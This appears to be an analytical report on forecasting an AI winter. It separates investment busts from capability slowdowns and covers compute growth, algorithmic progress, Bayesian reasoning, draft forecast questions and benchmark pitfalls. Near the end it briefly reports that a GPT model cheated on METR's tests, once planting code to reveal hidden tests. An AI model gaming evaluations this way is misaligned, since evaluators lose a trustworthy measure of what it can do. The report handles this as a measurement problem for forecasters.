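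Even after a freeze, a large AI developer would have many thousands of chips, so on this evidence it could keep finding improvements for years. But among experiments that used significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments, later tests on larger models, and whatever the leading laboratories keep secret. He counts every improvement equally, whether it saved 5% of the compute or 90%.

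*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines the size of the savings. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements from a small model, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They argue that most of the rest comes from methods that save a larger fraction of the compute as models grow.

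The clearest example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An older design, the LSTM, needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a fairly modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By extrapolation, the gap was about 350 times at the scale of 2023's largest models. According to Barnett, the researchers who invented the Transformer used a single machine with eight chips. Although the discovery was cheap, developers had to spend more each year to get its full benefit.

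Barnett and Gundlach et al. can therefore both be right. If compute were frozen, researchers would keep finding new methods, but the old ones would stop becoming more valuable. Standard estimates include this growth in value in algorithmic progress, even in a year when nobody has a new idea. If this growth in value accounted for half of the measured progress of 3.5 times a year, a freeze would start the capability winter at once, leaving only 24% of the old rate in the first year and 16% in the second, again with β at 1.

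Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency beyond the amount of compute has no effect. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but further research that raises it to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also grows.

That case is far-fetched, and the evidence for milder ones has gaps. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models with at most 29 million adjustable weights and extrapolated to much larger ones. They included no methods later than 2023 and left out the training that produces reasoning models. Nobody knows whether those newer gains depend on scale in the same way. The one-half in the example is therefore only a guess, but it is probably too optimistic to assume that none of the measured progress depends on scale.

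### Research done by AI

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, and they might make up for some of the missing compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They multiply three quantities. The first is how much algorithms gain from extra research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. The second is how much capability rises when algorithms improve, which they put at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency. The third is how much each additional ECI point raises research productivity. Progress keeps accelerating if the product exceeds 1, which requires each point to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

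Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each additional point on the index raises engineers' productivity by 9%. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive, after about 16 points of progress on the index. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points is about a fourfold increase. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each additional point has been growing.

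Feedback too weak to cause runaway progress could still considerably reduce the slowdown from a bust. At 9% per point, each improvement in algorithms would make later research more productive, offsetting a little over half of the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the formula for frozen compute, this is like lowering β from 1 to about 0.4, which gives the 50%, 35% and 27% in the top row of the table. At 15%, the feedback would offset all of the increasing difficulty, so algorithms would keep improving at their original rate. Total progress would hold at about 61% of its old pace, because only the contribution from compute growth would be lost.

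These figures assume that better AI researchers need no more chips than earlier ones, but in practice AI researchers need a lot of computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total R&D compute stopped growing, any further increase in that share would leave less for experiments or training. Even a large number of AI researchers with good ideas would achieve little if they had to wait for chips to test those ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that the need for experiments could limit progress but leaves experiments out of its model. Attempts to measure how well research labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

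AI may also speed up some parts of the work and not others. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them free, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would jump and then slow until AI could help with the other step.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration suggests the feedback had become stronger by autumn 2026. If that estimate is right, the pessimistic rows of the table are harder to defend. But Anthropic doubled its pace while it had a large and growing supply of chips, so its record cannot show how well AI would do research when chips were scarce. AI-run research would probably make a bust less damaging, but there is little reason yet to expect it to replace all the lost compute.

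### After the money returns

If funding came back after two or three years, the lasting damage would depend on how quickly developers could catch up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple possibilities for a laboratory that pauses its larger training runs. The laboratory might resume at its old rate of progress and stay behind by the length of the pause, or it might jump to where it would have been without the pause. The actual outcome would probably be somewhere between the two.

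In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, capability recovers fully if compute returns to its old path. Slower algorithmic progress leaves more of the easy improvements undiscovered, and developers would find them quickly once they could run many experiments again. But to return to the old path, compute would have to grow faster than it did before the slowdown. If a developer's compute grows 1.26 times a year for two years instead of 2.2 times, it ends up with 1.6 times its original compute instead of 4.8 times. If growth then returns to 2.2 times a year, the developer stays about 17 months behind its old path permanently. To catch up within two more years, it would have to increase its compute about 3.8 times a year.

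AI Impacts also points out that progress makes further progress easier. A developer learns from each large training run how to do the next, so a run ten times larger than any before goes better for a team that has been scaling up steadily. New models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and generate data from users. A laboratory that misses two generations of models loses some of these benefits and cannot recover all of them when investors return.

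AI Impacts was considering legal limits on training, which could let chips and money accumulate outside the laboratories until the limits ended. A bust might leave a similar reserve if bankrupt companies' data centres stood idle, and a buyer could start using those chips within months. But chipmakers would have postponed new factories. By Epoch AI's estimates, a data centre takes one to two years to build and a factory for the most advanced chips four to five. Capability could therefore catch up in part very soon after a recovery, but the rest might take most of a decade.

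### Slower growth without a crash

Progress may slow even without a bust, so a forecaster who blames a bust for the entire gap between actual progress and the old trend will overstate its effect. Epoch AI argues that compute growth is likely to slow because larger projects take longer. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but the largest projects need new power plants and chip factories. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Investors who want to see a return before funding the next, larger project must therefore wait longer each time.

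The old trend would take OpenAI from $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects this around 2035. The value of OpenAI's compute would then grow about 1.5 times a year on average instead of 2.2. Under the proportional rule, progress would be roughly half as fast as before, leaving aside improvements in chips. Builders can sometimes work much faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical.

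*Slowdown After 2028* projects that money will limit the growth of compute. The raw compute of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, partly because chips improved but mostly because developers spent more. At that pace, a single system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the paper considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it argues AI companies could afford only after a transformative commercial success. If spending stopped growing but did not fall, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.4-fold a year. A 2,000-fold increase like the one expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

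Under the proportional rule, this levelling-off would slow progress to 27% of its earlier rate, slightly below the result of the first illustration, in which spending halved. The two start from different growth rates, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, it shows how much of the recent pace has depended on budgets rising every year. Another commenter on the post thinks its estimate is too pessimistic, because chipmakers would have to accept lower profits once customers stopped increasing their spending, and factories would keep expanding for a while. With that commenter's growth rate of 1.56 times a year, progress would continue at 35% of its earlier rate.

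The *International AI Safety Report 2026* connects such a slowdown to disappointing revenue. If data centres fail to earn a return, companies may sharply cut spending on larger training runs, and further gains would then depend more on algorithms. The report includes four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, and treats all of them as plausible. In one, progress stalls, and the possible causes include a large drop in investment, diminishing returns from larger training runs, and a lack of major breakthroughs. In another, progress slows but doesn't stall, partly because investors see lower returns and become less willing to pay for more compute, so the loss of funding is partly a response to disappointing technical results.

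## What a crash says about the technology

If AI shares crash and the next models disappoint, either may have caused the other, or something else may have caused both. Lost funding can slow research by slowing the growth of compute, and a slowdown in research can drive investors away. A blockade that stopped chip shipments from Taiwan, for example, would hurt AI companies' profits and leave their researchers short of chips.

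Each explanation leads to a different forecast. If lost funding caused the slowdown, research was going well until the crash. A forecaster can then start from the old trend, lower it in line with the fall in compute growth, and expect some recovery when the money returns. If research stalled first, the old trend was out of date before the crash, and new money may do little. If a blockade cut off the supply of chips, progress would depend on when they started arriving again, regardless of share prices.

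Timing helps to separate these cases. A crash takes a while to affect new models, because companies keep receiving chips they have already ordered and developers keep releasing models they trained months earlier. If models released in the first month or two after a crash are poor, the crash probably isn't the reason. A slowdown that begins a year later is harder to explain, because by then the loss of money, an unnoticed technical problem, or both could be causing it.

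### Four triggers

Suppose first that models stop improving. New releases from several companies would then gain little over their predecessors for months before share prices fell. One company's failed model is weak evidence of such a plateau, and a benchmark score that has stopped rising because it is close to 100% is no evidence of one. Even a real plateau doesn't have to cause a crash, as the flat period after GPT-4 showed.

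Shares can also fall because interest rates have risen, even if investors have not changed their minds about AI. Investors value AI companies largely for profits they expect many years from now, and higher rates reduce what those profits are worth today. If rates rise from 5% to 8%, the present value of $100 due in ten years falls by about a quarter, from $61 to $46. Higher rates hurt other borrowers too, so the shares and bonds of commercial property companies, for example, should fall at about the same time.

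This sign has become less reliable as AI companies have borrowed more, because trouble that began in AI could now raise borrowing costs in other industries. A forecaster should check which sector fell first and whether interest rates had already risen.

Customers may pay AI companies less than the companies forecast, even as benchmark scores keep rising. That could mean that customers are slow to adopt useful systems, or that the systems are less useful than their scores suggest. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why scores might overstate usefulness: benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade, their designers tend to compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. If results on realistic work are also improving, slow adoption is the more likely explanation.

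The remaining trigger is technical success. If several companies offer equally good models, customers can switch to the cheapest, and competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running the models. Suppose a developer sells 100 units of AI use at $10 each and spends $4 to run each one, which leaves $600 to pay for research and repay investors. Rivals then catch up, the price falls to $3, the running cost falls to $2.50, and use triples. The developer now has $150 left for research and investors.

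| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 300 |
| Revenue | $1,000 | $900 |
| Running cost | $400 | $750 |
| Left for research and investors | $600 | $150 |

Customers get three times as much AI for less money in total, while the developer has lost three quarters of the money it needed for its next model. Much the same thing happened to solar manufacturers. The signs are prices and profit margins that fall while use grows.

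Some of these signs were visible in November 2026. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price of $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for the previous model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and also cut its prices by 20%, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Meta was charging only $0.10 for a model meant for repetitive tasks.

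The best models were also close in performance. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable 5.2 led one widely used index at its most expensive setting but was level with its rivals one setting lower. None of this proves that margins had fallen, because the models may also have become cheaper to run.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a crash should change a forecaster's estimate of the chance that progress has stalled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecaster puts this chance at 10% beforehand. If progress has stalled, the chance of a crash is 80%. If it hasn't, a crash can still happen for other reasons, and its chance is 30%. Then

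chance of a stall after a crash = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 23%

In 1,000 such situations, progress would have stalled in 100, and 80 of those would end in a crash. Of the other 900, 270 would also end in a crash. Progress would therefore have stalled in 80 of the 350 crashes. A crash raises the probability that progress has stalled from 10% to about 23%, but it is still much more likely that progress has continued.

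Now suppose that interest rates had risen sharply just before the crash. The forecaster learns nothing about AI research from the rise, so the initial 10% chance of a stall stays the same. But higher rates make a crash more likely in either case, say 90% with a stall and 60% without one. The chance of a stall after the crash is then only 14%, because the higher rates could also explain the crash. Missed revenue forecasts or a price war would have a similar effect.

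| What came before the crash | Chance of a stall before | Chance of a crash if stalled | Chance of a crash if not stalled | Chance of a stall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 10% | 80% | 30% | 23% |
| A rise in interest rates | 10% | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Several weak releases | 30% | 80% | 30% | 53% |

The 53% in the last row is probably too high because it was calculated as if the crash provided new information. Investors may have sold because of the same weak releases that led the forecaster to raise the estimate from 10% to 30%. If that is the only reason they sold, the estimate should stay at 30%. A crash is stronger evidence when investors know something the forecaster doesn't, such as the results of an unreleased model.

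The 23% covers only the chance of a stall that began before the crash, so it is not the full chance of a capability winter. Funding cuts could still cause a slowdown later, and a forecaster has to estimate that chance separately, from the expected fall in compute growth.

### Had language models reached a plateau?

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, published by the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House on 16 December 2025, argued that technical disappointment might help to cause a bust. It suggested that talk of a bubble might stem from two pressures. One was that large language models were "hitting a performance plateau", with smaller improvements despite rising training costs. If this continued, it would undermine the belief in exponential improvement that justified part of the investment. The other was that AI companies had no clear route to profit, since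 hundreds of millions of people used products such as ChatGPT but reportedly far fewer paid for them.

The first pressure would be that models stop improving, and the second that customers do not pay enough. Chatham House did not predict a bust, and it acknowledged many technical breakthroughs in the preceding years, but it stated the plateau as a fact.

That was an understandable mistake in the autumn of 2025. In Epoch AI's table, the best ECI score rose only from 147.1 in mid-April to 150.3 in early October, about half the usual pace. It then rose nearly 5 points in the ten weeks before the article appeared, reaching 155.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 162.5, a rate of 15 points a year, which is slightly above the trend since the first reasoning models.

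Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 in November 2026, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That is about 18 points above GPT-5.2 Pro's score 11 months earlier. Scores from different editions of the index are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them together as new results arrive. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also describes a change in the statistical method. But differences between editions would have to account for nearly 15 of those points for the true gain to be slow enough for a capability winter.

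Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose much more steeply, but the problems changed partway through. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%. Two attempts together solved eight, so the number of attempts also affects the score. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

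Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a revised version in June that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven. On the revised version, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

The corrections cannot explain the whole rise. Even if GPT-5 Pro's six solutions were all to sound problems and it had also solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have solved 18 of the 41 problems left from the 48 in the earlier test. That is 44%, half of Fable 5's score.

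OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen, compared with 25% of the others, though the difference could be chance. Anthropic, which made Fable 5, has no such access.

Changing to a harder test can also make capability appear to collapse. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. If this result were put on the same chart as Tier 4, mathematical ability would appear to fall sharply, even though solving any of these problems is an achievement.

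The ARC-AGI tests are less useful for judging the plateau claim. ARC-AGI-2, the version in use in December 2025, consists of fixed visual puzzles, while its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar interactive games, so comparing scores between the two doesn't measure progress. The test harness, the software that connects a model to the test, also has a large effect on scores and can change which model ranks first. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scored a record 79% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 97.7% with one adapted to the developer's own tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% with an adapted harness.

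The ECI and FrontierMath are enough to reject the claim that the best language models had stopped improving, but they don't rule out a narrower plateau in work that can't be graded automatically.

### Reliability and returns per dollar

A weaker version of the claim is that models keep improving on tests without becoming dependable enough for ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including the two that lead the ECI, tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results as they would judge an employee's. The best models scored 65% on average, and none of the six met the standard for an employee.

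Tests of computer use show a similar gap. In one that thezvi cites, Fable 5.2 scored 89% with credit for partly finished tasks but 55% when only fully finished tasks counted. A customer who has to find and repair the missing part may save little time. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants.

Unreliable models can still be improving. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance-style projects, Anthropic reports 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. In an earlier trial, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate his own tasks, and the AI failed all of them. The two evaluations used different tasks, so their results do not give a rate of progress, but they do not support a plateau in real work either.

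Like Chatham House, the analyst Garran pointed to training costs, arguing in a DW report that AI companies had "already hit the wall" for economic reasons because these costs were soaring while bringing little improvement. Kebande (2026), in *The End of AI Exponentiation*, similarly describes rising costs and a limited supply of good training data as friction, but denies that progress is ending. He reports no new measurements.

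In one sense, returns to compute diminished throughout the boom. If compute grows 2.2 times a year while the ECI rises by a steady 14 points, each further 14 points takes 2.2 times as much compute as the last. After three years, the same gain takes more than ten times as much. Developers could afford this as long as revenue and outside investment grew quickly enough. Progress can therefore stay steady while returns to compute shrink, but the industry becomes more exposed to a fall in funding.

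*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. OpenAI made this comparison with Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting, so a typical customer would probably save less. Still, if most customers find a cheaper model good enough, the developer of the best model may struggle to recover its costs. Chatham House could therefore be right about profitability, even though it was wrong about the plateau.

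### When share prices rise

People can just as easily read too much into a rising market. With the first set of numbers in the Bayes example, the absence of a crash would lower the chance of a stall from 10% to 3%. But that result holds only if investors would probably notice a stall and sell. If they would not notice, a crash would be equally likely with or without a stall, so its absence would leave the estimate at 10%.

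Investors stayed optimistic through the flat stretch after GPT-4. The Shiller price-earnings ratio compares the price of large American companies' shares with their average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, the ratio rose above 30 in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release, a level it has historically passed only in a few periods of heavy speculation. By November 2025 it was above 40, close to its record of 44 from the dot-com boom. The ratio covers many companies that have little to do with AI, so it is only a rough guide to how investors saw the technology. Even an AI developer's own shares can rise for reasons that don't improve its models, such as lower interest rates or a competitor's failure.

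## Writing forecasts that keep markets and capability apart

In a survey on the chance of an AI winter by 2030, some people will answer about money and others about technology, so the average of their answers describes neither. A forecaster can avoid this by writing a separate question for each of the four things that can fall, and then asking how strongly capability depends on investment.

### Four questions

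Each question needs a source that anyone can check, a threshold, a window of time and a rule for missing data. The windows suggested here run from 2027 to 2030. The one for investment opens a year after the one for share prices, and those for compute and capability open a year later still, because a shock takes time to travel from share prices to models. For share prices, the wording might be:

> A basket starts with equal sums in the shares of Nvidia, Broadcom, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave at the last close of 2026. Will it close at least 40% below its highest close to date on any trading day in 2027 or 2028? The basket is valued at the exchanges' closing prices, adjusted for splits. If a company leaves the exchange, its shares are valued at what shareholders received for them, which may be nothing.

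A fall of 40% would be deeper than the Nasdaq's in 2022. A fixed list of companies works better than a share index, because index managers replace companies that shrink or fail.

For investment:

> Each year's total is the capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, plus the value of the assets they began to lease that year, taken from their published accounts and adjusted for inflation. Will the totals for 2028 and 2029 both be less than half of the higher of the 2026 and 2027 totals? A bankrupt company that stops building counts as zero. A company that keeps building but stops publishing a figure is left out of every year.

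Leases belong in the total because a company that starts renting its data centres from special-purpose vehicles would otherwise appear to be cutting back.

For installed compute:

> At the end of 2029, will the world's installed AI compute, in H100 equivalents, be less than 1.5 times what it was at the end of 2028? Take both figures from the same edition of Epoch AI's estimates, published by the end of 2030. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing them, estimate the growth from chipmakers' reported shipments and assume that owners retire 15% of their chips each year.

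Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses this unit, which converts all kinds of AI chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. The choice of unit matters because compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.5-fold would be less than half as fast as the slower of these.

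The size of the largest data centre would be a poor substitute for the total. Epoch AI expected no site to be much bigger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so the record for the largest site could stand for many months even during a boom. Counting chips by owner would also mislead, because cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Developers' spending on compute is a better guide to how much they can use. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

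For capability:

> By how many points will the highest ECI score among models released to the public by the end of 2030 exceed the highest among models released by the end of 2028? Both scores come from the first edition of the index that Epoch AI publishes after 30 June 2031. A missing score does not count as a lack of progress. If Epoch AI has not scored a leading model, or has stopped publishing the index, three judges named in advance decide the answer using at least two other tests run on models from both dates under the same conditions. If no such tests exist, the question is void.

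At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the gain would be 28 points over the two years. A gain below 8 points would be a capability winter. A gain between 8 and 14 points, less than half the recent pace, would be a capability slowdown. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A quarter of that pace would be 8.2 points over two years, so using OpenAI's figure would hardly change the threshold for a winter.

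METR's time horizon supports the same threshold. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 4 points a year, the horizon would double about every 15 months, close to the 16 months it would take at a quarter of the recent pace.

The investment question covers only American companies, so a forecaster should also record the gain among models from American developers. The judges are a version of the "resolution council" in *Long list of AI questions*, a panel that settles questions by judgment when a mechanical rule would not work.

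### Capability with and without a bust

The four answers still don't show how much a loss of money would matter for the technology. For that, the forecaster needs a pair of conditional questions:

> If the answer to the investment question is yes, what is the chance that the best ECI score rises by less than 14 points between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030? If the answer is no, what is the chance?

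Only one of the two conditions will come true. The question that depends on the other condition is then void, and nobody gains or loses from their answer to it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecaster puts the chance of a financing bust at 40%. The forecaster also puts the chance of a capability slowdown, counting a capability winter as a severe one, at 35% with a bust and 10% without. Then

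chance of a slowdown = 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 20%

| | Slowdown | No slowdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bust** | 14% | 26% | 40% |
| **No bust** | 6% | 54% | 60% |
| **Total** | 20% | 80% | 100% |

If this forecaster tells a journalist that there is "a 40% chance of an AI winter", readers who understand a winter as a failure of the technology will think the risk is twice the 20% that the forecaster believes. The 40% is the chance of a bust, and most of that (26%) is the chance of a bust without a slowdown. A careless summary of the same forecast could also put the chance of a "winter" at 14%, if the word means both events together, or 46%, if it means at least one of them.

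The table also helps catch inconsistent answers. With these conditional chances, the total chance of a slowdown has to be between 10% and 35%, however likely a bust is. If the forecaster answers 40% when asked about a slowdown alone, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

The loss of funding doesn't necessarily explain the difference between 35% and 10%. Some busts would happen because research had already stalled, and those raise the 35% even if funding has no influence on progress. To isolate the effect of funding, a forecaster could ask about a bust that follows a sharp rise in interest rates while new models are still improving on trend.

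### Forecasts people have already made

In spring 2023, an AI governance researcher put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. One reader objected that the dot-com crash would probably have met this definition even though internet use kept growing, and put the chance of such a fall above 30%. The researcher agreed that the definition was permissive but said this was deliberate, because a winter seemed unlikely even by that standard.

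The definition is about money, but most of the reasoning behind the 5% was about technology. The researcher thought a winter would happen mainly if AI systems stopped becoming more useful, and discussed whether chips and larger models would keep improving and whether data would run out. The researcher mentioned an economic downturn only briefly, among other possible causes. If a bust without a technical failure is reasonably likely, as in the table above, good arguments about the technology cannot justify such a low probability.

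So far the technical arguments have held up well, and investment has soared instead of halving. But the forecast still has years to run, and the absence of a bust is weak evidence for it. If the risk was the same every year, a 40% forecast made in 2023 still implied a better than three-in-four chance of no bust by November 2026, while a 5% forecast implied about a 97% chance. The researcher also expected products such as ChatGPT to be profitable within one or two years, which is hard to grade because a product can earn more than it costs to run while its developer still needs investors to pay for research.

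*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet that Remmelt and Marcus made in May 2025. Marcus would pay $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026, and Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it didn't. At those odds, Remmelt breaks even if the chance of a crash is one in six. The bet defined a crash as at least two of three things: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion.

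All three criteria measure sales, so share prices could collapse and lenders could stop funding data centres without any of the criteria being met. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* later pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably already earned too much in both years for Remmelt to win. That left at most the Nvidia criterion, which isn't enough by itself. Remmelt could therefore be right about a crash in late 2026 and still lose. Fixed dollar amounts soon become outdated in an industry that grows this fast, so the investment question above uses a fraction of an earlier peak.

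Some questions on forecasting websites use "winter" in yet another sense. Anthony (2018) asked Metaculus forecasters, in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, to predict the end-of-2021 value of an index made up for the question. They predicted −0.632 and the result was −0.5. That result is clear, but nobody can tell from it alone whether investment or technology had changed.

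*Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, a question on the user-written prediction market Manifold, stood at 24% in September 2025. It resolves yes only if somebody takes significant action to halt AI development and capabilities appear to stop increasing for at least 12 months. An ordinary bust would not count, because nobody intends it. The 12-month rule is also risky, because the flat stretch after GPT-4 lasted about that long.

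"AI winter" had a 42% chance in Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, ahead of benign superintelligence at 30%. The 42% is the chance that an AI winter will be the main reason humanity survives, given that it does, not the chance of an AI winter by 2035. The creator planned to choose the winning option from public evidence and expert consensus, but experts might well disagree about whether a bust counts as an AI winter if progress continues.

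Questions that avoid the word "winter" are easier to use. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) is about installed compute and allows up to a year after the window closes for estimates to appear. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is about capability. At one point, its traders considered a score of 170 to 175 the most likely, at 29%. Its unusually careful rules name a judge, Eli Lifland, and cover what happens if Epoch AI changes its method, which it did in November 2026 while people were still betting.

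| Question or forecast | What it measures | Would a financing bust alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% forecast of 2023 | Investment | Yes |
| Remmelt and Marcus | Revenue | No |
| Metaculus on compute in 2028 | Installed compute | No, though it would lower the answer |
| Manifold on the ECI in 2026 | Capability | No |
| Manifold on a deliberate winter | Capability and intent | No |

A published forecast can also leave out financing risk without mentioning it in the headline. The AI Futures Project, whose leaders produced the scenario *AI 2027*, gives median dates for major advances in AI. Its 2026 medians assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which means that nobody runs out of money for chips. One input in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) is how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates a twofold speed-up. He expects the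 gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, to double every five months at present, so a twofold speed-up would become threefold after five months and fivefold after ten.

If a published forecast assumes that funding continues, a reader who thinks a bust is possible has to account for that risk. Suppose an advance has a 50% chance of arriving by the published median date if funding continues, and the reader thinks a bust would reduce this to 20%. If the reader puts the chance of a bust at 40%, the overall chance is 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 20% = 38%, so the reader's own median date should be later than the published one.

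### How capability questions fail

A question about capability can get the wrong answer even when nobody is mistaken about AI, most often because the measure stops working. METR warned in May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the uncertainty was already very large below that. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which amounts to 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

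METR has since added much longer tasks, though Kinniment and colleagues still say capabilities are getting harder to measure. New tasks also make it harder to compare new models with old ones. When METR changed its tasks earlier, for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. And because METR doesn't test every important release, a long wait for a new record may mean only that METR was doing other work.

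Models can also cheat on tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited flaws in METR's tests instead of solving the task, and in one case it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. Anyone writing a question about time horizons should therefore name the version of the task suite, compare only models tested on that version, and count cheated runs as failures. If METR reports only that a horizon is "at least" some value, the judge can use that figure to show progress but not a stall.

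Scores on single benchmarks approach their maximum even sooner, and they respond to the same progress at very different rates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests that are equally hard by its measure. As a model's ECI score rises from 140 to 150, its expected result rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. A question about reaching 70% would therefore resolve yes on ARC-AGI and no on WeirdML for the same model. An index such as the ECI reduces this problem.

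But an index changes too. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, including the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath. ECI scores shift between editions, so the wording above requires both scores to come from the same edition.

Epoch AI gives a model a score only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark might not qualify, and the record would then appear to stall even though capability had advanced. Under the forecast's wording, a missing score therefore does not count as a lack of progress.

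The choice of harness can change a benchmark score more than a year of research does. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted for OpenAI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Both sides of a bet on whether a model would pass 80% could have claimed to win. The question should name the harness and the number of attempts, and use the same ones at the start and end of the window. Limiting the cost also helps. Manifold's rules for its ECI question exclude a result if the AI's compute cost more than paying a human to do the same work.

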